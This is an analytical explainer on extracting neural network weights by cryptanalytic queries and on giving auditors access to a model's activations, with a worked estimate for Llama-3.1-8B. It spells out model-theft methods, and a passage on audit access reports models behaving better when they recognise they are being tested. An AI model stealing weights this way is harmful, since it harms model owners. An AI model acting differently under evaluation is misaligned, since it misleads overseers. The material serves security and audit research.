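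*Navigating the Deep* avoids this search by combining the votes with the linear system for signs, in which a neuron that is off has the value zero. Suppose a layer has eight neurons but the attacker can get only five independent equations. The attacker takes the three neurons that the votes most strongly indicate are off, sets their values to zero and solves for the other five. On the 1.2-million-parameter network from Canales-Martínez and colleagues' experiment, voting alone got 15 signs wrong in this test, and the combined method got none wrong. As in the original experiment, the attacker started with the correct signatures.

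With these changes, the attack ran from start to finish on two networks with eight hidden layers and stopped in the seventh layer of a third network.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Time | Result | Inputs unaffected by missing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 8 of width 8 | 6,793 | 300 million | 1 h 47 min | All layers, some weights missing | 75% |
| 3,072 | 8 of width 8 | about 25,000 | 930 million | 19 h 31 min | All layers, some weights missing | 73% |
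| 784 | 8 of width 16 | 14,481 | 590 million | over 8 h | Six layers, and 12 of 16 signatures in the seventh | – |

For the network with 3,072 inputs, the attack recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output, but 98% of the network's weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. In layers three to eight, it recovered between 90% and 95% of such weights. A single missing weight in the fourth layer, which affects the output for 23% of inputs, accounts for most of the gap in the last column. For inputs where no missing weight affects the output, the copy's output is within 0.04% of the original's. All these percentages refer to random inputs with entries between −1,000 and 1,000, so they don't show how well the copy would classify pictures.

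### When the attacker sees only a label

Many classifiers return only a label, such as "cat", without scores. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gave the first attack for this case. It applies to networks with a single output, where the label depends only on whether that output is positive. For a network with n neurons in k hidden layers, the number of queries grows in proportion to 2ⁿ and the computation in proportion to n·2^(n² + n + k). Going from eight neurons to nine would multiply the computation by about 300,000. The attack extracted networks with up to 100,000 parameters in a few hours, but a network with enough inputs can have that many parameters and very few neurons.

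Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2025) introduced a much faster method in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. It follows the boundary between two labels, which is straight except where it bends because a neuron switches on or off.

Suppose the 2-2-1 network from the first section returned only "low" for outputs below 5.5, "high" for outputs above 16 and "medium" in between. The boundary between low and medium bends at (0.5, 0.5), and the one between medium and high bends at (2, 0). The second neuron causes both bends, so it switches along the line through these points, x₁ + 3x₂ = 2. This gives the signature (1, 3) and a bias of −2 on the same scale. With more inputs, each bend is a flat piece with two dimensions fewer than the input space, and the attacker can check whether two pieces could lie on the same neuron's boundary.

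#### Matching the bends

Checking every pair of bends is slow, since a real attack might collect a million of them. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues excluded this step from their running times and acknowledged that a naive implementation of it would take weeks.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, found faster tests. One uses the directions perpendicular to the label boundary on either side of a bend. In the example these are (6, −3) where the second neuron is off and (5, −6) where it is on, and their difference is the neuron's weights, (1, 3). The attacker can't learn the lengths of these vectors from labels, so can't subtract them directly. But if one neuron causes two bends, some combination of each pair points along its weights, so the four vectors span at most three dimensions, whereas four unrelated vectors would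 normally span four. A second, even faster test estimates the direction of the neuron's weights from each bend separately and checks whether the two estimates are nearly parallel.

For 2,000 bends, the second test cut matching time from 847 hours to about a minute. Chen, Tang and colleagues then tried both tests on a digit classifier with 64 inputs, four hidden layers of 64 neurons and 17,290 parameters. The table shows what they recovered from labels alone.

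| Hidden layer | Signatures recovered | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64 of 64 | 21 million | 3 min |
| Second | 64 of 64 | 1.8 billion | 4.2 h |
| Third | 26 of 64 | 4.9 billion | 6.6 h |

They estimate that the earlier matching method would have taken two months on the second layer. In a network with about 935,000 parameters, they also recovered the first layer's signatures and 238 of the second layer's 256. However, they used the network's true gradients to find the bends, which a real attacker couldn't do, and neither experiment was a complete extraction.

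#### Signs from labels

The 2025 method finds a neuron's sign by walking along the label boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer switches. A neuron tends to influence later layers more when it is active, so the shorter walk is probably on the side where it is active. The method averages over 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron. In the experiments on trained networks, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues read the quantities the method needs from inside the network.

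*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* gets the sign from bends that the attacker has already collected. Where a neuron is on, its weights contribute to the direction of the label boundary, as they do to (5, −6) in the example. The angle between that direction and the neuron's weights therefore varies more from bend to bend where the neuron is on than where it is off. With 50 bends per neuron and no further queries, an improved version of this test found 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five of a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons.

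### Is the running time really polynomial?

The claim that labels-only extraction takes polynomial time assumes the attacker can find bends for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute this assumption. They trained networks with 20 layers of up to 256 neurons to classify digits and clothing, and measured how often each neuron was on for random inputs. For the neurons in each layer that were closest to being always on or always off, the probability of the rarer state fell exponentially with depth.

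The number of bends an attacker finds for a neuron is roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the neuron is on. A neuron that is off for one input in a million therefore yields bends about 250,000 times less often than one that is on half the time. If a neuron never switches, no number of queries will reveal its boundary.

A copy of the network can safely leave out neurons that are always off. A neuron that is always on still affects the next layer, and Ito and colleagues show that leaving it out causes an error in the next layer's weights that more precise arithmetic can't remove. Earlier researchers had noticed such neurons but thought them less important. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found none in their network, and *Navigating the Deep* argues that the copy's last layer can absorb their effect.

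To handle neurons that are always on, Ito and colleagues propose cross-layer extraction, which works out such a neuron's effect from bends in the next layer. This works because a ReLU neuron that never switches off is a linear function. If h = u·x + c for every input x the attacker can try, and the next layer multiplies h by a, then the next layer receives (au)·x + ac. The attacker needs only this combined term, not u and a separately. The copy matches the original unless an input switches the neuron off.

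Whether extraction is polynomial therefore depends on the goal. An exact match on every input can require finding events whose probability shrinks exponentially with depth, at least for an attacker who draws inputs at random, but a copy that is right except on those rare inputs doesn't. The exponential trend was measured on two kinds of trained classifiers, and the measurements don't show whether a better search could switch the rarely switching neurons sooner.

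*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* reports the first complete labels-only extraction of trained deep networks, using cross-layer extraction and the new sign test. Carlini and colleagues had earlier demonstrated extraction on a network whose weights didn't come from training. The new targets classified 28 by 28 pixel images of digits or clothing into ten labels. They had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, or about 14,000 parameters. Each copy gave the same label as the original on more than 98% of 100,000 Gaussian noise inputs, but agreement on actual images could be higher or lower.

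### Several output numbers instead of one

If a network returns a whole vector of raw outputs, the slopes of all of them change when a neuron switches on or off. The change is a matrix in which every row is a multiple of the neuron's signature. A user who reads the residual stream on both sides of a feed-forward block sees the same kind of matrix.

If the second neuron of the 2-2-1 network also fed another output with a weight of 4, the rows would be (−1, −3) and (4, 12). The same rounding error would distort the second row a quarter as much as the first. Abad and colleagues fit a single signature to all the rows, which takes no extra queries because each query already returns every output. The benefit was clearest when the network computed in 32-bit arithmetic.

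For neurons in the last hidden layer, the columns also give the outgoing weights up to scale. Recovering these weights adds little to an attack, since the last layer is easy to recover once the attacker knows the others. Abad and colleagues say that it doesn't directly strengthen end-to-end extraction.

### Networks of unknown shape

All the attacks described so far assume that the attacker knows how many layers the network has and how wide they are. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on raw outputs that works out both as it runs. For each layer, the attacker starts with a guess of 1 for the width, runs part of the attack, and repeats this with larger guesses until the results fit.

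An attacker can check a guessed layer width against the next layer's signatures. If a layer has 8 neurons and the attacker guesses 10, the recovered weights in the next layer end in exactly two zeros, because the two extra neurons don't exist. If the guess is 8 or less, no such zeros appear. The attacker can also use Carlini and colleagues' original sign test, which compares the output at a critical point with the outputs at two nearby inputs. Exactly one of the nearby outputs matches if the width is right, and neither matches if it is too small.

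The last hidden layer needs its own test because no hidden layer follows it. The attacker recognises this layer by checking that each neuron's effect on the output is the same at every critical point. Shen and colleagues completed end-to-end extractions this way on a range of ReLU networks, including some whose layers widen. Keeping the architecture secret therefore gives little protection to networks that an attacker could extract if the architecture were known.

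### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer, common in image models, slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes one neuron at each position. Canales-Martínez and colleagues pointed out that this is a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat, and concluded that their attack would work on it without changes. The attack would not work unchanged on networks with max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small window.

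Max pooling adds a second kind of kink, where two neurons in a window tie for the largest value. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (2026) uses these kinks as extra information. For example, when a kernel (2, −1) slides along a row of three pixels, the two neurons compute 2x₁ − x₂ and 2x₂ − x₃, and they tie where 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ = 0. The first coefficient is the kernel's first weight and the last is its second weight with the sign reversed, so this single tie determines the kernel up to scale and sign.

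The labels-only attack by Chen, Tang and colleagues also uses the fact that every position has the same kernel. They can combine bends from different positions instead of having to find the same neuron twice. The table compares their results on LeNet-5, a small image classifier, with those of an earlier labels-only attack by Sun and colleagues on a version of LeNet-5 that averages over each window.

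| Attack | What the attacker sees | Pooling | Convolutional layers recovered | Queries | Time | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* | Raw outputs | Maximum | Both | 160 million | 42 h | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Label | Maximum | Both | 2.1 billion | 13 h | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Sun and colleagues | Label | Average | Second only | 5.4 billion | 191 h | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

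The times come from different papers, so they don't show precisely how much faster one method is than another. The kernels are also small, with 150 weights in the first layer and 2,400 in the second, even though the first layer's kernels produce 4,704 neurons.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, recover the architecture of such networks as well. A neuron in a fully connected layer has nonzero weights for all its inputs, but one with a 5 by 5 kernel has them only in a 5 by 5 patch of each input channel. The patch size gives the kernel size, and the distance between neighbouring patches gives the step by which the kernel moves. Ties between neurons reveal the pooling window. The method identified the architecture of every network they tested, both from raw outputs and from labels. They also report that others have extracted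 deeper convolutional networks in the style of VGG, a family of image classifiers, layer by layer from raw outputs.

### Activations without a kink

Researchers have extended the basic attack to PReLU, a version of Leaky ReLU whose slope is learned in training. The attack does not apply directly to smooth activation functions, because they have no kinks to find.

The difficulty is already visible with one hidden layer. If neuron j has weights wⱼ, pre-activation zⱼ and outgoing weight vⱼ, the second derivative of the output along a direction e is

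v₁σ″(z₁)(w₁·e)² + v₂σ″(z₂)(w₂·e)² + …

In a ReLU network, every term in the second derivative is zero except at a kink, where only one neuron contributes. With a smooth σ, all the neurons contribute, but some smooth functions come close to having a kink. The second derivative of SiLU is 0.5 at zero and about −0.0004 at 10, so a neuron whose input is near zero stands out if the other neurons' inputs are far from zero. The attacker would still have to account for the small contributions from those neurons, which a ReLU network doesn't produce.

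Asselineau, Derbez, Fouque and Minaud study this problem in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-linear Activations* (2026). Liu and colleagues list that paper among the extensions of the raw-output attack beyond ReLU. Smooth activations therefore no longer rule out an attack in principle.

### Precision and size

Rounding remains a serious obstacle. According to Foerster and colleagues, the small input changes in the sign test typically change the output by about 10⁻⁹. A 64-bit format can represent a change that small in a number near 1, but neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. Larger input changes would be easier to detect but might switch other neurons on or off. *Navigating the Deep* names rounding errors as the main limit on its end-to-end attack. When the attacker already has the earlier layers, the main limits are interference from deeper neurons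 in narrow networks and the computation needed to compare critical points in wide ones. Coqueret and colleagues judge that very deep networks remain difficult even with that paper's improvements.

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, consider the polynomial-time attacks unsuitable for the larger convolutional networks in their study, which compute in 16-bit arithmetic. They say the attacks need high precision and are restricted to small or simple ReLU networks, mostly ones whose layers narrow. Shen and colleagues' results weaken the point about narrowing, but the other restrictions still apply to the experiments above.

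None of this work reports a comparable extraction of a complete transformer. The output-only results in earlier sections cover a language model's last matrix, up to an unknown factor, and single attention layers that accept arbitrary vectors as input. The largest network that *Navigating the Deep* attacked from the first layer to the last has about 25,000 parameters, while Llama-3.1-8B has roughly 300,000 times as many.

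## How do the two routes compare in queries, data and precision?

The table compares the two routes on two networks from Carlini and colleagues' 2020 experiments, 80-40-20-1 and 784-128-1. Only the last row comes from an experiment, and the rest are calculated. The first row uses the linear bound, which is the greatest input width plus one. The second applies the earlier correction for ReLU, assuming that every neuron is on half the time, with enough margin to keep the risk of any neuron falling short below about 1%.

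| Access | 80-40-20-1: queries | 80-40-20-1: numbers returned | 784-128-1: queries | 784-128-1: numbers returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, invertible σ | 81 | 4,941 | 785 | 101,265 |
| Read, ReLU | about 250 | about 15,000 | about 1,830 | about 236,000 |
| Outputs only, ReLU | 371,000 | 371,000 | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |

For 784-128-1, the attack uses almost 3,800 times as many queries as the linear bound. But each query with read access returns 129 numbers, one for each hidden neuron and one for the output, while each query in the attack returns only one. If we count returned numbers instead of queries, the factor falls to 29, or 13 with the correction for ReLU. For 80-40-20-1, it falls from about 4,600 to 75, or 24 with the correction.

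A better attack could use fewer queries, but it would still need about 100,000 to work on 784-128-1 networks in general. Such a network has 100,609 weights and biases, but its outputs don't determine the scales of its 128 hidden neurons. That leaves 100,481 unknowns, and each query gives one equation. The 2020 attack used about 30 times as many queries as this minimum, so a better one could use up to about 97% fewer.

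Read access therefore saves a moderate amount of data and a lot of computation. An ordinary computer solves 785 linear equations in a fraction of a second, while the outputs-only attack took up to an hour on this network. On deeper networks, that attack takes much longer and may fail.

### What the cost depends on

| Factor | Read access | Outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Samples grow in proportion to a layer's input width | Queries grow at least with the number of weights, and wide layers have more critical points to sort |
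| Depth | No extra queries, but more numbers per query | More queries for each layer, and less control over the deeper ones |
| Activation function | n + 1 samples if σ is invertible or the interface returns pre-activations, about (n + 1)/p for ReLU | Most attacks need the kinks of ReLU or a similar function |
| Architecture | The hook points and the lengths of the vectors reveal most of it | The attacker can work it out during the attack |
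| Precision | Limits how accurate the weights are | Can make the attack fail |

Knowing the architecture matters less than it used to. Liu and colleagues extracted a small convolutional network of unknown architecture in 159 seconds with about 1.5 million queries. Working out the architecture took 17 of those seconds and about 214,000 of those queries, all of which the attack needed anyway to find the weights.

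The activation function still matters a lot to an attacker who sees only outputs. Smooth functions have no kinks, so they need a separate method, such as the one by Asselineau and colleagues. An attacker with hook points on both sides of each matrix doesn't need to care which function follows the matrix.

### Why query counts flatter the attacker

A matrix with m rows and n columns, together with a bias, has m(n + 1) unknowns. Each number the interface returns gives at most one equation, so it must return at least m(n + 1) numbers, however the user divides them among queries. Recovering the 784-128-1 network comes close to this minimum. Of the 101,265 numbers in the table, 100,609 are needed, one for each weight and bias. The other 656 are surplus readings of the output.

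The user needs fewer numbers if the weights have exploitable structure. For instance, an m by n matrix of rank r has only r(m + n − r) free numbers, so a 4,096 by 14,336 matrix of rank 64 would have about 1.2 million instead of 58.7 million. The repeated weights of a convolutional layer also reduce the number of unknowns.

A user who can only read needs the layer's inputs as well as its outputs, while a user who writes the inputs already knows them. The inputs add n numbers to every sample, which doubles the amount of data for a square matrix. In a simple network, collecting them requires no additional reading, because they are the outputs of the previous layer, which the user is already reading.

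The same trade-off between queries and data appears when predicting something about a network without recovering its weights. Sarangi and colleagues built a predictor, HiddenProbe, that feeds a fixed set of learned inputs to a network and reads the activations of every layer. It did as well as or better than ProbeGen, an earlier method that reads only the final outputs, with at most half as many inputs. But HiddenProbe has more numbers to process for each input, and it took 156 seconds for a pass over 55,000 small networks, compared with 109 for ProbeGen. The saving in queries is also far smaller here than for exact recovery, since a prediction doesn't need every weight.

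### A full-size calculation

Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, is a dense model, so every token passes through all of its matrices. Meta publishes its dimensions along with its weights. It has 32 blocks, a residual stream of width 4,096, feed-forward layers of width 14,336 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Its matrices have no biases, so recovering each one takes as many samples as the matrix has inputs.

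Suppose an interface kept the weights of such a model secret but offered a hook point on each side of every matrix. The table gives the minimum data that a user with read access would have to download to recover the weights. It assumes exact readings and full-rank inputs, and its counts of numbers cover all 32 blocks.

| Matrices | Input width | Samples | Weights | Numbers returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
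| W_Q, W_K and W_V | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.8 billion | 1.3 billion |
| W_O | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.5 billion | 1.1 billion |
| W_gate and W_up | 4,096 | 4,096 | 3.8 billion | 4.3 billion |
| W_down | 14,336 | 14,336 | 1.9 billion | 8.5 billion |
| Output matrix | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.5 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Token table | One token | 128,256 | 0.5 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Total | – | – | 8.0 billion | 16.2 billion |

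The token table stores the vector that represents each token at the start of the computation. The user reads these vectors directly, so every token in the vocabulary has to appear once. The gains in the normalisation steps add only about 266,000 numbers.

Within a block, W_gate, W_up and W_down are the largest matrices, with 58.7 million weights each. W_down needs the most samples because it has the widest input, and it accounts for over half of the download. Most of W_down's data is inputs, because each sample contains 14,336 input numbers but only 4,096 output numbers.

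Each token provides one sample for W_down, so the required 14,336 samples take roughly 11,000 words of English. The model accepts up to 131,072 tokens at a time, so they fit in a single request. Even a request containing the whole vocabulary once would fit.

At two bytes each, the 16.2 billion readings take up 32 gigabytes, twice the size of the 16-gigabyte file of weights. Downloading the readings over a 100-megabit connection would take about 43 minutes. Solving the equations would take on the order of 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, which a fast desktop computer could do in a few minutes.

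A user with write access could reduce the download to 8.0 billion numbers, the same size as the weight file, because the interface wouldn't need to return any inputs. The download couldn't get much smaller unless the weights had some structure to exploit.

The gap between queries and data widens as models grow. Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model in the same family, has feed-forward layers of width 53,248. Recovering its W_down matrices would take 3.7 times as many tokens as recovering those of the small model, still few enough for one request, but the model has 50 times as many weights.

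### What 16-bit readings do to the fit

These counts assume exact readings. Large language models often run in bfloat16, which keeps between two and three significant digits. Rounding a matrix's output to this format changes each number by up to 0.4%, and typically by about 0.17%. The inputs add no error if the interface returns them in the model's format, because they are exactly the numbers that the hardware multiplied.

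Let X be the matrix of inputs, u the true weights of one neuron, z the exact readings and e the rounding errors. Least squares returns u + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe instead of u. If ‖·‖ stands for the length of a vector and κ for the condition number of X, then

‖error in u‖ / ‖u‖ ≤ κ · ‖e‖ / ‖z‖

In the first example of write access, the zero vector and two unit vectors had a condition number (κ) of about 3.7, so an overall reading error of 0.17% can change the weights by at most 0.6%. For the three inputs that lay almost on a line, κ was about 2,000 and the limit on the change is 340% for the same reading error, so the recovered weights might be unrelated to the true ones.

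The bound describes the worst case. Rounding errors usually behave much like independent random noise, and then surplus samples help. If the inputs also vary equally in all directions, the typical relative error in a neuron's weights is about

η · √(n/(N − n))

where η is the relative error of a reading, here 0.17%, and N is larger than n. Twice the minimum number of samples gives an error of 0.17%, and eleven times the minimum gives 0.05%.

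Taking only the minimum number of samples, N = n, works badly because a square matrix of random inputs almost always has some direction in which the inputs barely vary. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the typical error would be about 20%. A user who reads Llama-sized layers in bfloat16 would therefore want at least twice the minimum, which raises the download from 32 to about 64 gigabytes. Natural activations vary much less in some directions than in others, so using them would require even more samples.

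If the model stores its weights in bfloat16, rounding can also help the user recover them exactly. Bfloat16 allows only a limited set of values, each 0.4% to 0.8% away from its neighbours. Once the error is well below half that distance, rounding the estimate to the nearest allowed value gives the exact weight. With eleven times the minimum number of samples, this should work for nearly all weights of typical size or larger. A weight ten times smaller than typical lies among values spaced ten times more closely, so it would need about a hundred times as many samples beyond the minimum.

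Taking more samples helps only if the inputs are new, because repeating an input usually returns the same rounded number. If rounding always went towards zero, all the readings would be too small, and the weights would come out about 0.3% too small however many samples the user took.

Rounded inputs cause another lasting error. Suppose the model computes in 32 bits, but the interface rounds the activations to 16 bits before returning them. The user then fits the equations to inputs that are slightly wrong. If the true inputs vary by s along some direction and the rounding adds independent errors of size η, least squares multiplies the weights along that direction by

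s² / (s² + η²)

For s = 0.01 and η = 0.0017, the estimated weights are 2.8% too small. If s is no larger than η, they are half their true size or less. Taking more samples doesn't remove this error, because the estimate converges to the wrong value. A user with write access can avoid the error by choosing inputs that the format represents exactly, such as zeros and ones.

### Why attacks on outputs need more digits

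Carlini and colleagues point out that infinitely precise arithmetic would make many parts of their attack much simpler. The weak spot is the second difference. If the interface rounds each output to a multiple of s, the second difference can be off by as much as 2s. The correct value is εv|w·e|, where ε is the size of the step, e its direction, w the neuron's weights and v its effect on the output. The relative error can therefore reach

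2s / (εv|w·e|)

If s = 2⁻³¹ (about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰), the step is 10⁻⁶ and v|w·e| = 0.001, then the second difference is 10⁻⁹ and the error can be almost as large.

Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested rounding of this size in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*. The rounding made the 2020 attack fail completely, although it changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion on average. The same rounding would hardly affect a user who reads activations. If the readings are around 1 in size, the relative error in the weights would stay below one in a million even with a condition number of 2,000.

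Later attacks tolerate rounding better. Abad and colleagues tested their method in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, but only for recovering signatures, which is one step of an extraction.

### Errors that pass from layer to layer

An attacker who peels off layers has to compute the inputs of each new layer from the weights already recovered. Suppose a second-layer neuron has the pre-activation h₁ + h₂, and two queries produce the hidden vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0.9), so the pre-activations are 2 and 1.9. For simplicity, assume both kinds of user know these pre-activations.

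A user with read access also sees the hidden vectors, so the equations are

a₁ + a₂ = 2

a₁ + 0.9a₂ = 1.9

and the solution is a₁ = a₂ = 1. The attacker has to compute the hidden vectors. If a small mistake in the first layer turns 0.9 into 0.91, the second equation becomes a₁ + 0.91a₂ = 1.9. The solution is then a₁ = 0.89 and a₂ = 1.11. An error of about 1% in one hidden value has become an error of 11% in both weights, because the two hidden vectors are so similar. The attacker would use these weights to compute the inputs of the third layer, where the same could happen again.

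For example, if the error grew by a factor of 100 at every layer, an error that started in the sixteenth digit of a 64-bit number would leave no correct digits after eight layers. Carlini and colleagues limit this growth by refining each layer before moving on to the next.

With read access, the interface supplies the inputs used to fit each layer, so an error in one layer's weights does not affect the fit of the next. The thirtieth layer is therefore no harder to fit than the first, provided its inputs are equally varied and the readings equally precise.

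A user might give up some of this independence to save data. In the Llama calculation, the input to W_down is SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x. After recovering W_gate and W_up, the user could compute this vector from the 4,096 numbers in x instead of downloading its 14,336 numbers. That would cut the minimum download from 32 to 23 gigabytes, but errors in the recovered W_gate and W_up would then carry over into the estimate of W_down.

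### When the copy runs

Separate fits keep errors apart only while the user is solving for the weights. When the finished copy runs, each layer receives the output of the copied layer before it, with whatever errors that contains. Let Eₖ be the relative error after layer k, δ the error that each layer's own weights add, and L the factor by which a layer stretches or shrinks an error in its input. In the worst case,

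Eₖ = L · Eₖ₋₁ + δ

If δ is 0.1% and the model has 32 blocks, the error at the end depends heavily on L.

| L | Error after 32 blocks |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 3.2% |
| 1.1 | 20% |

These figures assume that all the errors point in the same direction. If their directions are random and L is 1, the errors partly cancel and the total is about 0.6%. A low error in every layer therefore doesn't guarantee a low error in the final output, so the user has to test the whole copy against the original.

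The original model's rounding error is a useful standard for judging the precision of recovered weights. A model that runs in bfloat16 already has errors of about 0.17% in the output of every matrix. Recovered weights that are accurate to 0.05% add less error than that, so the copy would differ from the original by about as much as the original differs from a more precise version of itself.

Even differences that small can change the generated text. When two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, a slight change can reverse their order. If the copy then generates a different token from the original, all its later tokens depend on different preceding text. Comparing the two models' logits on the same text is therefore a better test of the recovered weights than comparing the text they generate.

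## What does this mean for giving researchers and auditors access to a model's internals?

Interfaces with hook points on both sides of a matrix already exist, although the public ones serve models whose weights are also public. The best documented are the NNsight software library and NDIF (the National Deep Inference Fabric), which runs NNsight experiments on a shared cluster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built them because few researchers can run the largest models themselves. In their survey of interpretability research, 60.6% of the papers since February 2023 studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

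### How an experiment runs on NDIF

An NNsight user writes ordinary PyTorch code inside a block that records the operations instead of running them. NNsight turns the recording into an intervention graph, which lists the operations and their connections to the model. A getter copies a value from the model into the experiment, and a setter puts a value from the experiment into the model. Both can attach to the inputs and outputs of any module, and users can also read gradients. The combined graph of the model and the experiment must have no loops, so an experiment can use a reading from block 5 to overwrite something in block 10, but not the other way round.

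NNsight then sends the graph to NDIF as text. NDIF's servers already have the model in memory, and they run the experiment's operations between the model's own. The user gets back only the values they marked with .save().

A common experiment copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how much the answer changes. NDIF can compute that change on the server and return a single number. Petals, an earlier service, sends the hidden states to the user's computer and waits for the edited versions before continuing. NDIF was much faster at such experiments over a connection of about 60 megabytes per second. Researchers therefore have a practical reason, besides secrecy, to leave activations on the server.

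Some tools offer fewer hook points. *vLLM-Lens*, a library from the UK AI Security Institute, reads and writes only the residual stream. It ran a full evaluation on Kimi-K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, in under five minutes.

### The same service with secret weights

NDIF hosts open-weight models, so recovering their weights would reveal nothing secret. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that NDIF gives no access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, but they consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt the design while keeping their parameters secret.

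NNsight's design would need changes before a closed service could use it. Its experiments work with a copy of the model's parameters and can even update it, so the service would have to keep users from saving that copy. Even then, a user could recover weights by setting a matrix's inputs to unit vectors and saving its outputs, or by saving its ordinary inputs and outputs and solving the equations offline.

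Researchers or auditors could also solve the equations on the server. Least squares takes a few lines of PyTorch and returns the weight matrix. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, the saved results would be 16 gigabytes, the same size as the weight file, and no activations would leave the cluster. Allowing only results to leave therefore doesn't protect the weights unless there is also a limit on what a result can contain.

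### Why auditors want more than outputs

Bucknall and Trager (2023) made an early case for such access in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. From a literature review and interviews, they found that many evaluations at the time needed only the model's answers, but interpretability research often needed to inspect and change its internals. They recommended that companies build research APIs for trusted outsiders, with core features that included logits and fine-tuning but not activations. Even without activations, this access carried a risk, because the attack on the last layer, published the following year, works from logits.

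Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that access to weights, activations and gradients lets auditors mount stronger attacks on a model, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. They also discussed technical, physical and legal safeguards that would keep the security risks small.

The argument has since grown stronger because some models recognise tests, and a model may behave better when it thinks someone is evaluating it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed the model's remarks about being tested from its written reasoning. Using probes, Anthropic found unspoken awareness of testing in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%. An auditor who read only the text would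 see just the awareness that the model put into words, which occurred at a rate of 0.8%.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get activations by default wherever they have reason to suspect such behaviour. It also wants endpoints that let evaluators suppress a model's awareness of being tested, which is a form of write access. Apollo does these evaluations itself, so it would benefit from this access, but the Mythos figures come from Anthropic.

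In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access into three levels. At AL1, evaluators see only outputs. AL2 adds limited information, such as logits and some activations. AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, including the ability to change the model's internal states. Charnock and colleagues expect tests to miss fewer dangerous capabilities when evaluators have deeper access.

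They also warn that AL3 could let evaluators recover a model's parameters, and they suggest reducing the risk with an API that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers. Such an API stops an evaluator from copying the weight file, but the evaluator can still compute the weights from the activations available at AL3. Short evaluations wouldn't prevent this either, because the readings needed to recover an 8-billion-parameter model take less than an hour to download. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and some evaluators have had less than a week.

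### What providers worry about

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts and rated the risks of different kinds of access. They rated read access to a model's internals as a high risk for model theft and write access as a medium risk. But they rated write access as the most dangerous overall, because someone could use it to tamper with the model or remove its safety controls. They describe the ratings as indicative. Google supported the work.

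A user who can read the activations on both sides of every matrix can compute the weights, so permission to read activations carries nearly the same risk of theft as permission to read the weights themselves. When Hurel and colleagues discuss the risk of read access, they have in mind the direct copying of weights or of the architecture. They also warn that long-term access lets a user extract information gradually, but they list this danger under ordinary queries rather than under reading internals, where it is greater because each new reading can add a linear equation for the weights.

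### Locking the model and the audit in one room

Several proposals put the model and the auditor's program in a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its memory with keys that even the machine's owner can't read. The processor also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, which both sides check before they send anything in.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. They used GPT-2, whose weights are public, as a stand-in for a secret model. The evaluation took under two hours.

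In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test with a model that really was secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Double Blind Evals*. Google supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The confidential test prompts came from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. The auditing institute AVERI encrypted the prompts and evaluated the model's answers. Each side uploaded its material to the enclave and had to approve the computation before it could run.

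In the pilot, Gemini relied on proprietary functions that the team couldn't replace with open ones, so AVERI had to accept some code it couldn't inspect. The guarantee also assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against the users, but here the cloud company, Google, owned the model. Google's services also signed and verified the report of which software was running. These gaps put the MLCommons prompts at more risk than Google's weights, which never left Google's cloud.

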